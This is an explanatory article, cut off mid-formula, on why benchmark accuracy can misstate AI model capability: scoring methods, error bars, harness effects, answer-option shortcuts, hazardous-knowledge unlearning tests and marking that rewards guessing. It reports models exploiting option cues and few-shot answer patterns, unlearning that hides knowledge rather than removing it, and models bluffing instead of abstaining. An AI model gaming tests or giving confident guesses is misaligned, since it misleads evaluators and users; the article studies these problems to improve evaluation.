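# Why benchmark accuracy can misstate what an AI model can do, and how scores are gamed

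## How a set of questions becomes one accuracy score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a marking rule. Researchers use it to compare AI models. The result is usually one percentage, the accuracy, which is the share of items a model gets right. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, and readers take them as a guide to its capability, meaning what it can do across a range of situations. The benchmark samples only part of that range.

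Benchmark scoring grew out of DARPA's need to tell whether the AI research it funded was making progress. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, had paid for early work that promised a great deal and delivered little. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), in the late 1980s the agency moved researchers onto concrete problems with public data and scored each system on examples that had not been used to build it.

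### From a question to a mark

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It writes by using those probabilities to choose one token after another. A model might be given this high-school mathematics question, an example from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020): "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The answer is B, because the list includes both of its ends. Someone who only subtracts 25 from 100 would choose A. A plausible wrong option like this is called a distractor.

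One way to get an answer out of the model involves no writing at all. The evaluator feeds in the question, the four options and the word "Answer:", then looks up how probable the model makes each of the tokens A, B, C and D. The most probable letter counts as the model's choice. If B gets 0.35 and A gets 0.30, the model has answered B, and it earns the same mark as a model that put 0.99 on B. A variant ignores the letters and scores the text of each option. For an answer $y$ of $m$ tokens, following a question $x$, the score is

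$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

Every term in that sum is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to score lower. Some evaluators compensate by dividing the sum by the answer's length. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues describe several such corrections in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), drawing on their experience running a popular evaluation library.

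The other way is to have the model write its answer. In Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a ready-to-run version of a science benchmark, the prompt tells the model to reply with the word ANSWER, a colon and one letter. In the version described in Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a program then deletes the model's reasoning, searches the rest of the reply for the letter and compares it with the key. Written answers have become more common partly because many commercial services do not reveal the probabilities, as Biderman and colleagues point out. The probability of a first token is also a brittle measure, so *BenchMarker* (2026) uses written choices instead.

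Either way, each item is scored 1 or 0, and that simplicity explains much of the appeal of multiple choice. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, date the format to a Kansas reading test of 1914. The US Army tried it on recruits at scale in 1917, and marking machines later made it cheap enough for schools and driving tests. AI researchers had another reason to adopt it. A model can phrase one correct answer in many ways, and the best automatic judges of whether two phrasings mean the same thing are themselves language models. Four lettered options remove the need to interpret the answer. The format also resembles human exams, so readers can compare a model's result with a person's. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues drew some of their items from practice material for the US medical licensing exam, where a test-taker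 at the 95th percentile gets about 87%. Balepur and colleagues found that 71% of the tasks in the published fact sheet for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, were multiple choice.

The counting question comes from MMLU, the benchmark that Hendrycks and colleagues built from 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, elementary mathematics and professional law among them. GPQA consists of 448 four-option questions by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, on which, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the field score 65% and skilled outsiders with web access 34%; its hardest 198 questions form GPQA Diamond. SWE-bench does without options: Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, took 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, and they count an item as solved if the model's change to the code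 applies cleanly and the project's associated tests all pass. (The best model in 2023 solved 1.96% of them. Later versions include SWE-bench Verified, with more reliable items, and the more demanding SWE-bench Pro, as *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) recounts.)

### From marks to a percentage

Write $s_i$ for the mark on item $i$, 1 if correct and 0 if not. Over $n$ items the accuracy is their mean:

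$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

A model that picks at random among $k$ options is right with probability $1/k$, so the chance level is 25% with four options. In the 2020 results of Hendrycks and colleagues, the three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would give, while the largest reached 43.9%. A score on a four-option test is therefore informative only above 25%. The chance level on SWE-bench is close to zero, because a random edit to a large program will hardly ever fix a bug.

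How far should anyone trust the second digit of a score? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that could equally have gone into the benchmark. Another draw would have given a somewhat different accuracy, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. A mark that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent marks divides the variance by $n$, and the square root brings it back to the scale of the score:

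$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model scores 80% on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/198} \approx 0.028$, or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 5.6 points, to each side of the score, from 74.4% to 85.6%. Halving the interval's width would require four times as many questions, or 792, and a specialist has to write each one.

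This noise also affects comparisons between models. In December 2025 Inspect Evals recorded 65.2% on GPQA Diamond for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 71.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 92.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with standard errors of 3.4, 3.2 and 1.8 points. Gemini's lead is far too large to be luck, but the 6.5-point gap between the other two might be. If their scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 4.7 points. The gap would then be 1.4 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. But both models answered the same questions, so an easy or hard selection could raise or lower both scores. Miller therefore recommends comparing models question by question. If the two models' marks had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would drop to about 3.3 points and the gap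 would be right at the threshold. The actual correlation can't be calculated from the headline percentages, so testing the gap properly requires each model's question-level results.

Repeating each question removes only part of the uncertainty in a score. Liquid AI runs each of the 198 questions five times and averages all 990 marks, which reduces the effect of the model's answers varying from one try to the next. The score still depends on which questions are in the set, so putting 990 into the formula instead of 198 would make it look more precise than it is. Miller works out a case in which the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right, and even unlimited attempts remove only two thirds of the variance.

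*New Report*, a statement from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions on the test, from generalised accuracy, which covers the larger population of similar questions. The 5.6 points apply to generalised accuracy. The interval for accuracy on the 198 questions alone is narrower, because the only remaining uncertainty comes from the model's own inconsistency. Many published comparisons give neither interval. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, of which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

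### The harness

The harness is the software, prompts, tools and settings that an evaluator uses to run a model and mark its answers. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, examines what varies in how GPQA Diamond is run. Popular libraries word the instruction differently and set the default temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0, 0.5 or 1. When the group tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI has released for anyone to run, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for a benchmark of 198 questions. Developers' own figures mostly hold up too. For example, Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI's own run gave 84.8%, with a standard error of 2.6 points.

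An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, such as a file editor and a command line. For agents, the harness includes these tools, so a SWE-bench score measures the model and its harness together. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moves GPT-5's result by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%.

### Score, ranking and capability

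"This model got 80% on GPQA Diamond" is a score, "this model beats that one" is a ranking, and "this model is good at graduate-level science" is a claim about capability. Each needs more evidence than the one before, but people move from one to the next without noticing.

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what is needed to draw broader conclusions from a score. A score is evidence of how a model would do on similar questions if the model is independent of the test items (for instance, its developers did not train it on them), the items are independent draws from one pool, and there are enough of them. Extending the result to other benchmarks of the same ability requires evidence that performance holds up when the questions and the marking change. Concluding that the model has the ability takes an argument as well as data. The argument must show that the items capture the essentials of the ability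 and cover its range, and that the marking rule reflects what doing it well means.

Models can keep the same ranking on new test data even when their scores change. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. When researchers built a new test set following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more firmly than claims about how often a model will be right. This finding is encouraging for language models but not conclusive, because image classifiers are fairly similar to one another and language models have a far wider range of uses.

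A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was saturated long ago, with accuracies around 99.87%. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation with the index $e^{-R^2}$, where $R$ is the gap between the scores of the first and fifth best models divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is near 1 when the top five are indistinguishable. The researchers count 0.7 or more as high, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors, and 29 of their 60 benchmarks reached that level.

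That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The formula uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that huge benchmarks do not dominate, and this inflates the noise. With the ordinary formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same band, although the ordering from least to most saturated hardly changes. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can be high even where all the leading models do badly. Saturation is not always a defect, since on a good test it can mean that models have mastered the task.

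Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The ability is the construct, and accuracy is a proxy that evaluators measure in its place. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises the two ways the psychologist Samuel Messick thought a test could fail to measure its construct. It can leave out part of the ability, as a mathematics benchmark would if all its items were like the counting question and none required a proof. Its scores can also depend on something besides the ability. Biderman and colleagues gave ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to an older model called GPT-NeoX-20B. It scored 72.4% when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts and 26.5%, about chance, when they had it choose a letter. The lower score reflected the model's trouble with the lettered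 format, which hid what it had learned about science.

Neither failure shows up in the standard error. Ten thousand more lettered questions would have given a very precise estimate, but still only of how well GPT-NeoX-20B handles lettered questions. Validity, in Messick's sense, is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test, so the same MMLU result can be decent evidence of textbook knowledge but poor evidence that a model would make a good tutor.

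### Who relies on the scores

Developers use scores to track their own progress and to sell their models. Biderman and colleagues describe evaluations as advertisements, and link this to pressure from the money invested in the largest models. Buyers use scores more warily. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who work with AI in research, products or policy. A low score could rule a model out, but a high score was seldom enough to decide on one, and people in product and policy roles often needed further tests. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common this is, and they are now two years old. According to Akhtar and colleagues, benchmark results also help shape decisions about investment, policy and regulation.

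Because so much depends on an accuracy score, developers have good reason to work on the score itself. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems optimise for it.

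## What the answer options give away in multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice score can misstate ability even when no developer has tried to raise it, because the right answer is among the options and the test-taker only has to tell it apart from the wrong ones. One question in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question, asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen gas doubles its volume at constant temperature. Nine of the options are numbers followed by the unit J/K. The correct option is 0, with no unit. Someone who has never heard of entropy could pick it because it looks different from the rest.

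### Choosing and answering

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the difference between writing an answer and choosing one. Let $A_Q$ be the set of all correct answers to a question $Q$. A model that answers in its own words must find a response $R$ that belongs to $A_Q$ among all the texts it could write. In a multiple-choice test, the model receives $Q$, one correct answer $a$ and several wrong ones, $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, and it succeeds if it picks $a$.

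Picking $a$ is never harder than checking whether a given answer is right, since anyone who can check answers can go through the options and take the one that passes. Checking can be harder than picking, because knowing that exactly one option is right helps someone choose among the options but doesn't help them judge a single answer that may be wrong. In the MMLU counting question, for instance, a rough estimate rules out 22 and 23, which leaves a 50% chance of guessing correctly between 75 and 76.

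People rarely give a language model a set of answers to choose from. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites an analysis of conversations shared by ChatGPT users, in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple choice. So if answer options make questions much easier, a multiple-choice score will overstate how often those users get a right answer.

### How far the options alone can go

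To measure how much the options reveal, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They trained it on the benchmark's training set if there was one and otherwise on half of the test, and they always scored it on items it had not seen. The last column below converts accuracy $A$ on questions with $k$ options to $(kA-1)/(k-1)$, a scale used by Raman and colleagues on which 0% is guessing and 100% is a perfect score.

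| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Distance from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Several of these benchmarks are revised versions of earlier ones. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, was revised after two researchers showed that an odd-one-out rule did well on the first version. The new version has only two options per question, but most of the answers can still be worked out from the options alone. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up selection from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The fine-tuned model got 87% on HellaSwag and slightly higher on GoldenSwag, so the cleaning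 made things slightly worse by this measure. MMMU-Pro asks about images, and the model saw neither the image nor the question.

Wrong options written by language models seem to contribute to the problem. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write its extra wrong options, and SuperGPQA, an expansion of GPQA, also relied on language models. Chandak and colleagues also tested an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a model, and options-only accuracy was 61%, against 39% for the original. A likely reason is that wrong options from one source share a style that the right answer lacks.

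These numbers show that right and wrong options differ in ways a program can learn, but not that a model being tested uses those differences when it can also see the question. Without the fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, well above chance but far below the 41% it got with fine-tuning. Raman and colleagues also gave the options alone to models that hadn't been trained for the task. For most of them, MMLU-Pro was harder to exploit than MMLU, the opposite of what the fine-tuned model suggests. Two models from the French company Mistral were exceptions. Extra wrong options apparently make a benchmark harder to exploit for a model that hasn't seen it before, but not for one that has learned its patterns. The second case is plausible because test questions often end up in training data.

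Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, looked for the same influence in ordinary models that could see the question. For each item, they took the model's two highest-scoring options and measured the gap between their scores with the question left blank, then how much the question added to that gap. If the gap with the blank question was larger than the amount the question added, they counted the decision as driven by the options. This happened in roughly 20% to 40% of decisions when the prompt listed the options, and in 50% to 60% when it didn't and the evaluators compared the probability the model gave each answer's text. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were mostly less affected. A decision driven by the options can still be correct, so these percentages can't be subtracted from a score. The models tested (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and an early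 Mistral) are now old.

### Marking answers in the model's own words

The obvious remedy is to remove the options, but that brings back the problem of interpreting what the model wrote. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the model under test is given only the question and writes a free-form answer. A second language model then compares that answer with a reference answer, given the question, and decides whether they mean the same thing. The second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. In the more familiar "LLM-as-a-judge" method, the judging model has no reference answer, so it more or less has to solve the problem itself to decide whether a response is right.

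They first tried this on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Answers there are short numbers or expressions, so a rule-based program can establish whether a free-form answer is truly correct. The question was how well each cheaper way of marking agrees with the truth, item by item. Raw agreement is a poor measure of that. If a model is right 70% of the time, a marker that stamps everything "correct" agrees with the truth on 70% of items. Scott's $\pi$ removes the agreement that chance would produce:

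$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2.$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of items on which the two markings agree, $p$ and $q$ are the shares that each marks correct, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A $\pi$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose multiple-choice marking counts a model as right on 80% of items, the true figure is 50%, and the two markings agree on 66% of items. Then $P_e = 0.65^2 + 0.35^2 = 0.545$, so most of that agreement would be expected by chance, and $\pi = (0.66 - 0.545)/0.455 \approx 0.25$.

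The actual $\pi$ for multiple choice was 0.26. Answer matching reached 0.97 with a matcher of only 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a model several hundred times larger, reached 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 when it had to judge answers without the reference. Another variant showed the model one option at a time and asked whether that option was true. Its average was nearly right, about 50% compared with 52% from answer matching, but its $\pi$ was 0.43 because it credited the model with many of the wrong items.

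The comparison slightly favors answer matching, because the matcher and the rule-based program mark the same free-form answer, while multiple choice records a separate attempt, and a model's answers sometimes vary between attempts. But that variation should produce errors in both directions, and 85% of the multiple-choice errors were items marked right that the model could not answer correctly without the options. A larger limitation is that these results come from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on one kind of mathematics.

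Rules can't determine whether an answer in ordinary language is correct, so two of the researchers graded about 800 responses each on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond by hand, using web search and calculators. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Multiple-choice results again agreed with human grading much less.

Removing the answer options also changed how the models ranked. Among 17 models, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all small commercial chat models, moved up when they had to write their answers, and some open models, such as WizardLM 2, dropped. On GPQA Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points, and the best model in the comparison scored 60%. Today's models are far stronger, so the size of the fall may have changed. A benchmark that looks saturated with options may therefore still be hard without them. Testing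 without options need not cost more, because the savings from shorter replies roughly paid for the matcher. When models had options, they wrote longer replies, often solving the problem first and then going back over the list when nothing matched.

Answer matching also shrinks a benchmark, because many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. "Which of the following is correct?" is meaningless alone, and many other questions need the options to show how specific an answer should be, or have several good answers of which only one is listed. An automatic filter kept 5,500 of the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, and the human graders then approved 493 of the 800 they examined. The remaining questions are weighted towards science and engineering, with far fewer from law, history and psychology, so a free-form MMLU-Pro tests a narrower ability than the original. GPQA Diamond went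 from 198 questions to 126, and with that few questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

Chandak and colleagues also did not test what happens when a model tries to fool the matcher, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest publishing a multiple-choice score alongside the matcher's score, so that a model that does well only with the matcher arouses suspicion. Translations, summaries, proofs and computer programs have no single reference answer to match, so they need another kind of marking.

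### Reasoning with the options in view

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. When given answer options, such a model can substitute each one into an equation or discard the impossible ones, as well as pick out the odd one out. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, varying whether the model received the options, whether they came before or after its reasoning, and whether they included "none of the above".

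Their measure of exploitation compares accuracy with options, $A_{MC}$, and accuracy without them, $A_{FT}$, after allowing for luck. With $k$ options,

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right but only 60% of the same questions in free form, which is about the size of the drop on GPQA Diamond. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest would, on average, get a quarter of the remaining 40% right, for a total of 70%. Guessing would therefore account for half of the 20-point gap. The formula gives the other half, $(0.80 - 0.25) - 0.60 \times 0.75 = 0.55 - 0.45 = 0.10$, which Raman and colleagues attribute to information in the options.

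On the questions that a program could mark in both formats, models above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Nearly every model did better with options even when scores were adjusted for guessing, and reasoning models generally exploited the options more. Choosing the nearest option after a small arithmetic slip accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Some of the remainder may come from the marking, since the program rejected numerical answers that gave too many digits and included a wrong one, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points.

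The same experiments provide the best defence of multiple choice. When a model had to finish reasoning before it saw the options, and then name a letter immediately, its score remained a good proxy for its free-form performance. The harm comes from reasoning about the options, so evaluators can keep the format if they show the options only after the model has finished reasoning. However, most reasoning models won't name a letter without reasoning again once they see the options. Raman and colleagues could still run the test on Qwen3 models, which allow reasoning to be turned off, and found that these models gained more from the combination of question and options than any of the non-reasoning models did.

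Answer options can also hide the nature of a mistake. A summary that accompanied *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* at a 2026 conference warns that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to what went wrong. On the nitrogen question, Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated an entropy change of 2.88 J/K both with and without the options. That is correct for the gas alone, but the question asks for the total change, which is zero because in a reversible expansion the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. When given the options, the model chose 3.2 as the nearest because 2.88 wasn't listed. Anyone who saw only the letter it chose would conclude that it had made an arithmetic error, when it had actually left out the surroundings.

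### Option order, labels and "none of the above"

Earlier worries about the format concerned the order and labelling of the options. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) recount in *ABCD* that one group of researchers put the right answer in the same position throughout a test and found that accuracy changed greatly, because models were biased towards certain letters and positions. Another group replaced the letters with other symbols, which lowered accuracy more than shuffling the options did.

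Nowak and colleagues generated 1,000 questions by stringing together random words, gave each four options that were also random words, and marked one option as correct at random. Nobody can know the answer to such a question, so every model should score about 25%. They tested 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Some scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%.

Before each question, the models saw five worked examples, as is common in benchmark testing. When the researchers moved the right answer to, say, position B in the test question, they also moved it to B in the examples. A model could therefore score highly by continuing the pattern, and some wrote in their reasoning that they were doing this. A benchmark with a properly shuffled key has no such pattern, so the 95% figure is not an estimate of how much real scores are inflated. But it does show how readily models pick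 up cues unrelated to the question.

When the researchers replaced the letters with identical dashes and had the models write out their chosen answer in full, several models fell close to 25%, though others stayed around 50%. The same change on real benchmarks cut the variance between option orders to about a third, while average accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that order and labels mostly made scores on those benchmarks less stable and did little to raise them.

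Another way to test whether models depend on the options is to replace the right answer with "None of the other answers". *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. All six models tested scored lower on the altered questions than on the originals, by 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell the least, from 92.6% to 83.8%. Llama 3.3 70B fell the most, to 42.6%.

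Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning through the case. The result is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't establish it, because medical questions often ask for the best available step, and a test-taker who reasons well may still prefer a tolerable treatment to "none". No doctors took the altered test, so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to AI. The test also had only 68 questions, which makes the margins of error wide, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

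Raman and colleagues found a similar reluctance in a different setting. When "none of the above" was right, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose it 58% of the time. When the researchers withheld the question, the option was correct 25% of the time, but reasoning models chose it 56% of the time, apparently because they treated the task as a trick. A low score on questions with this option can therefore reflect biases about the option itself as well as poor reasoning.

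### Working out the missing question

Is it always a fault when a model succeeds without seeing the question? Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that it often isn't. They gave 12 models the options alone for 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks and then read the reasoning that the models wrote. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the reasoning was as shallow as critics feared. Offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, one model chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. (The question was about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. When the researchers swapped the engine for a gas stove, the trick stopped working.)

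More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that were false on their own, or tried to reconstruct the question. When they tried to reconstruct it and then chose the right answer, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when they chose the wrong answer. Someone who can infer from four statements about spiders and rabbits that the question is about food chains, and then answer it, clearly knows something about food chains.

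This evidence has two weaknesses. The reasoning a model writes before answering may not be what produced the answer, although the traces passed several standard checks. Balepur and colleagues also can't rule out that a model saw the item during training and might be recalling the question instead of inferring it.

How far this argument justifies the score depends on what the score is used for. Success by inference is good evidence that a model has some knowledge of a subject. But the score still overestimates how often the model will be right when a user asks an open question, because the user won't supply four answers to infer from. Raman and colleagues measured this overestimate, so the gap they found is the same whether or not the strategy is legitimate.

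*BenchMarker* counts an item as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone and their reconstruction of the question is wrong. Adding the second condition cut the share of suspect items on TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. Removing such items from 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models. The 6% is approximate, because the tool uses a language model to compare the reconstructed question with the original, and that model agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. Still, the drop suggests that options-only scores from fine-tuned models considerably exaggerate the defect.

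The more damaging flaw that audit found was bad writing. The auditors checked each item against 19 rules that educators use, such as stating the problem clearly in the question, making every wrong option plausible and having only one right answer. Educators consider an item unacceptable if it breaks two or more of these rules. By that standard, 64% of MMLU items are unacceptable, as are at least 90% of the items in seven of the 12 benchmarks. Items from real student exams had far fewer flaws than those written by crowdworkers or machines. Models averaged 75% accuracy on items with two or more flaws and 83% on the rest. Removing the flawed items moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing the same number of items at random did.

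A multiple-choice score can be too low as well as too high, and MMLU-Pro has both problems. Its machine-written distractors brought average accuracy down from 79% on MMLU to 63%, but the drop may not be due only to harder questions. The audit judged that the share of items with a "wrong" option that is in fact right had risen from 10% to 22%. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes. The official answer is "zero", and a distractor reads "does not change".

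### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Most benchmarks measure what a model can do, so an inflated score makes the developer look better. Shortcuts in the answer options cause a different problem in some safety tests, which measure what a model does not know. The best-known of these is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, according to *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026). The questions cover weapons-related knowledge that is harmless in itself, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Researchers use WMDP to test unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. According to *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), they usually take lower accuracy to mean that the model has forgotten more thoroughly, with 25% as the floor.

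*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. Three language models that saw the options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 biology items, whereas three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues set those 405 aside and treated the other 868 as the more trustworthy test.

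They then used both sets to test models of 6.9 billion parameters that they had trained from scratch. They trained one on ordinary data and the others on data they had filtered, loosely or strictly, to keep those models from learning about hazardous biology.

| Training data | All questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
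| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The full test overstates both what the strictly filtered model still knows and how much the filter removed. The model scores 15 points above chance on the full test but only 10 points above chance on the 868 questions. The filter's apparent effect is 13 points on the full test and between 8 and 9 points on the 868 questions.

Removing biology from the training data, though, lowered accuracy on the 405 questions in the middle column by 24 points. It should have made no difference if those questions could be answered purely by noticing which option is longest. Much of what looks like a shortcut must therefore have depended on knowing some biology, as Balepur and colleagues would predict. Discarding those questions removes some real evidence of knowledge along with the cues.

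O'Brien and colleagues also scored each answer text separately without listing the options, the cloze format, and there the filtered models were at chance. That sounds like proof of ignorance, but the format is a weak instrument. In the MATH experiment its agreement with the truth was only 0.07, lower than that of ordinary multiple choice, and Cho and colleagues found it the most swayed by the wording of the answers. (MATH calls for long reasoning and WMDP mostly for facts, so the comparison is a loose one.)

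Even a reliable test can't show that a model has lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models that had learned the hazardous material and then undergone circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. The treated models scored lower than the filtered ones on the multiple-choice questions, and closer to chance, which would usually be taken to mean that they had lost more of the knowledge. The researchers then trained both kinds further on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to biological weapons. The treated models quickly recovered their scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Since the same articles didn't help the filtered models, the treated models can't have learned the answers from them. Circuit breaking had blocked the use of the knowledge without removing it.

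A failed attempt at unlearning is just as hard to recognise from the score. Researchers usually use a fixed collection of documents to define what a model should forget, and they expect its score to fall to 25% once it has forgotten them. But *SHRED* (2026) reports that only 46% of the right answers to the cybersecurity questions shared even one distinctive word with the documents, and many of those matches were coincidental. A model could forget everything it had learned from the documents and still do well because it had learned the relevant facts elsewhere.

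The effort it takes to restore a model's score is more informative than the score itself. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the hazardous topics, over 10,000 steps, and the models resisted relearning far better than the treated ones. But the filtered models could answer correctly when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model that lacks the knowledge may still be able to use it once somebody looks it up.

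## How right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Most of the benchmarks described so far give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that doesn't know an answer loses nothing by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rule helps explain why language models still produce confident, plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. The paper compares the models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing.

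### Why abstaining never pays

The proof is short. Suppose a question has a finite set of plausible answers, at least one of which is right, and the model gives each answer $r$ some probability of being right. Then

$$\sum_{r} \Pr(r \text{ is right}) \geq 1,$$

so at least one of these probabilities must be above zero. Under right-or-wrong marking, the expected mark for an answer is simply its probability of being right. Some answer therefore has a positive expected mark, and abstaining always earns exactly 0. Even a model with no idea of someone's birthday can expect 1/365 of a mark for naming a date.

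Kalai and colleagues then checked how ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards (public rankings of models) score abstaining. Nine gave it no credit, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks replies to real users' requests out of 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a bluff may still score higher than "I don't know". Ten is a small sample, but developers quote many of these benchmarks when they release a model. A year later, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reported that four dominant benchmarks still gave no reward for abstaining.

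### Taking marks off for wrong answers

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 four-option questions. The first guesses on the remaining 40, gets about 10 right (more if the options contain clues) and scores about 70. The second leaves 40 blank and scores 60. The first looks better, although it can reliably answer no more questions than the second and has given about 30 false answers.

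The classical correction for guessing subtracts a fraction of the wrong answers $W$ from the right ones $R$, where $k$ is the number of options:

$$S = R - \frac{W}{k-1}.$$

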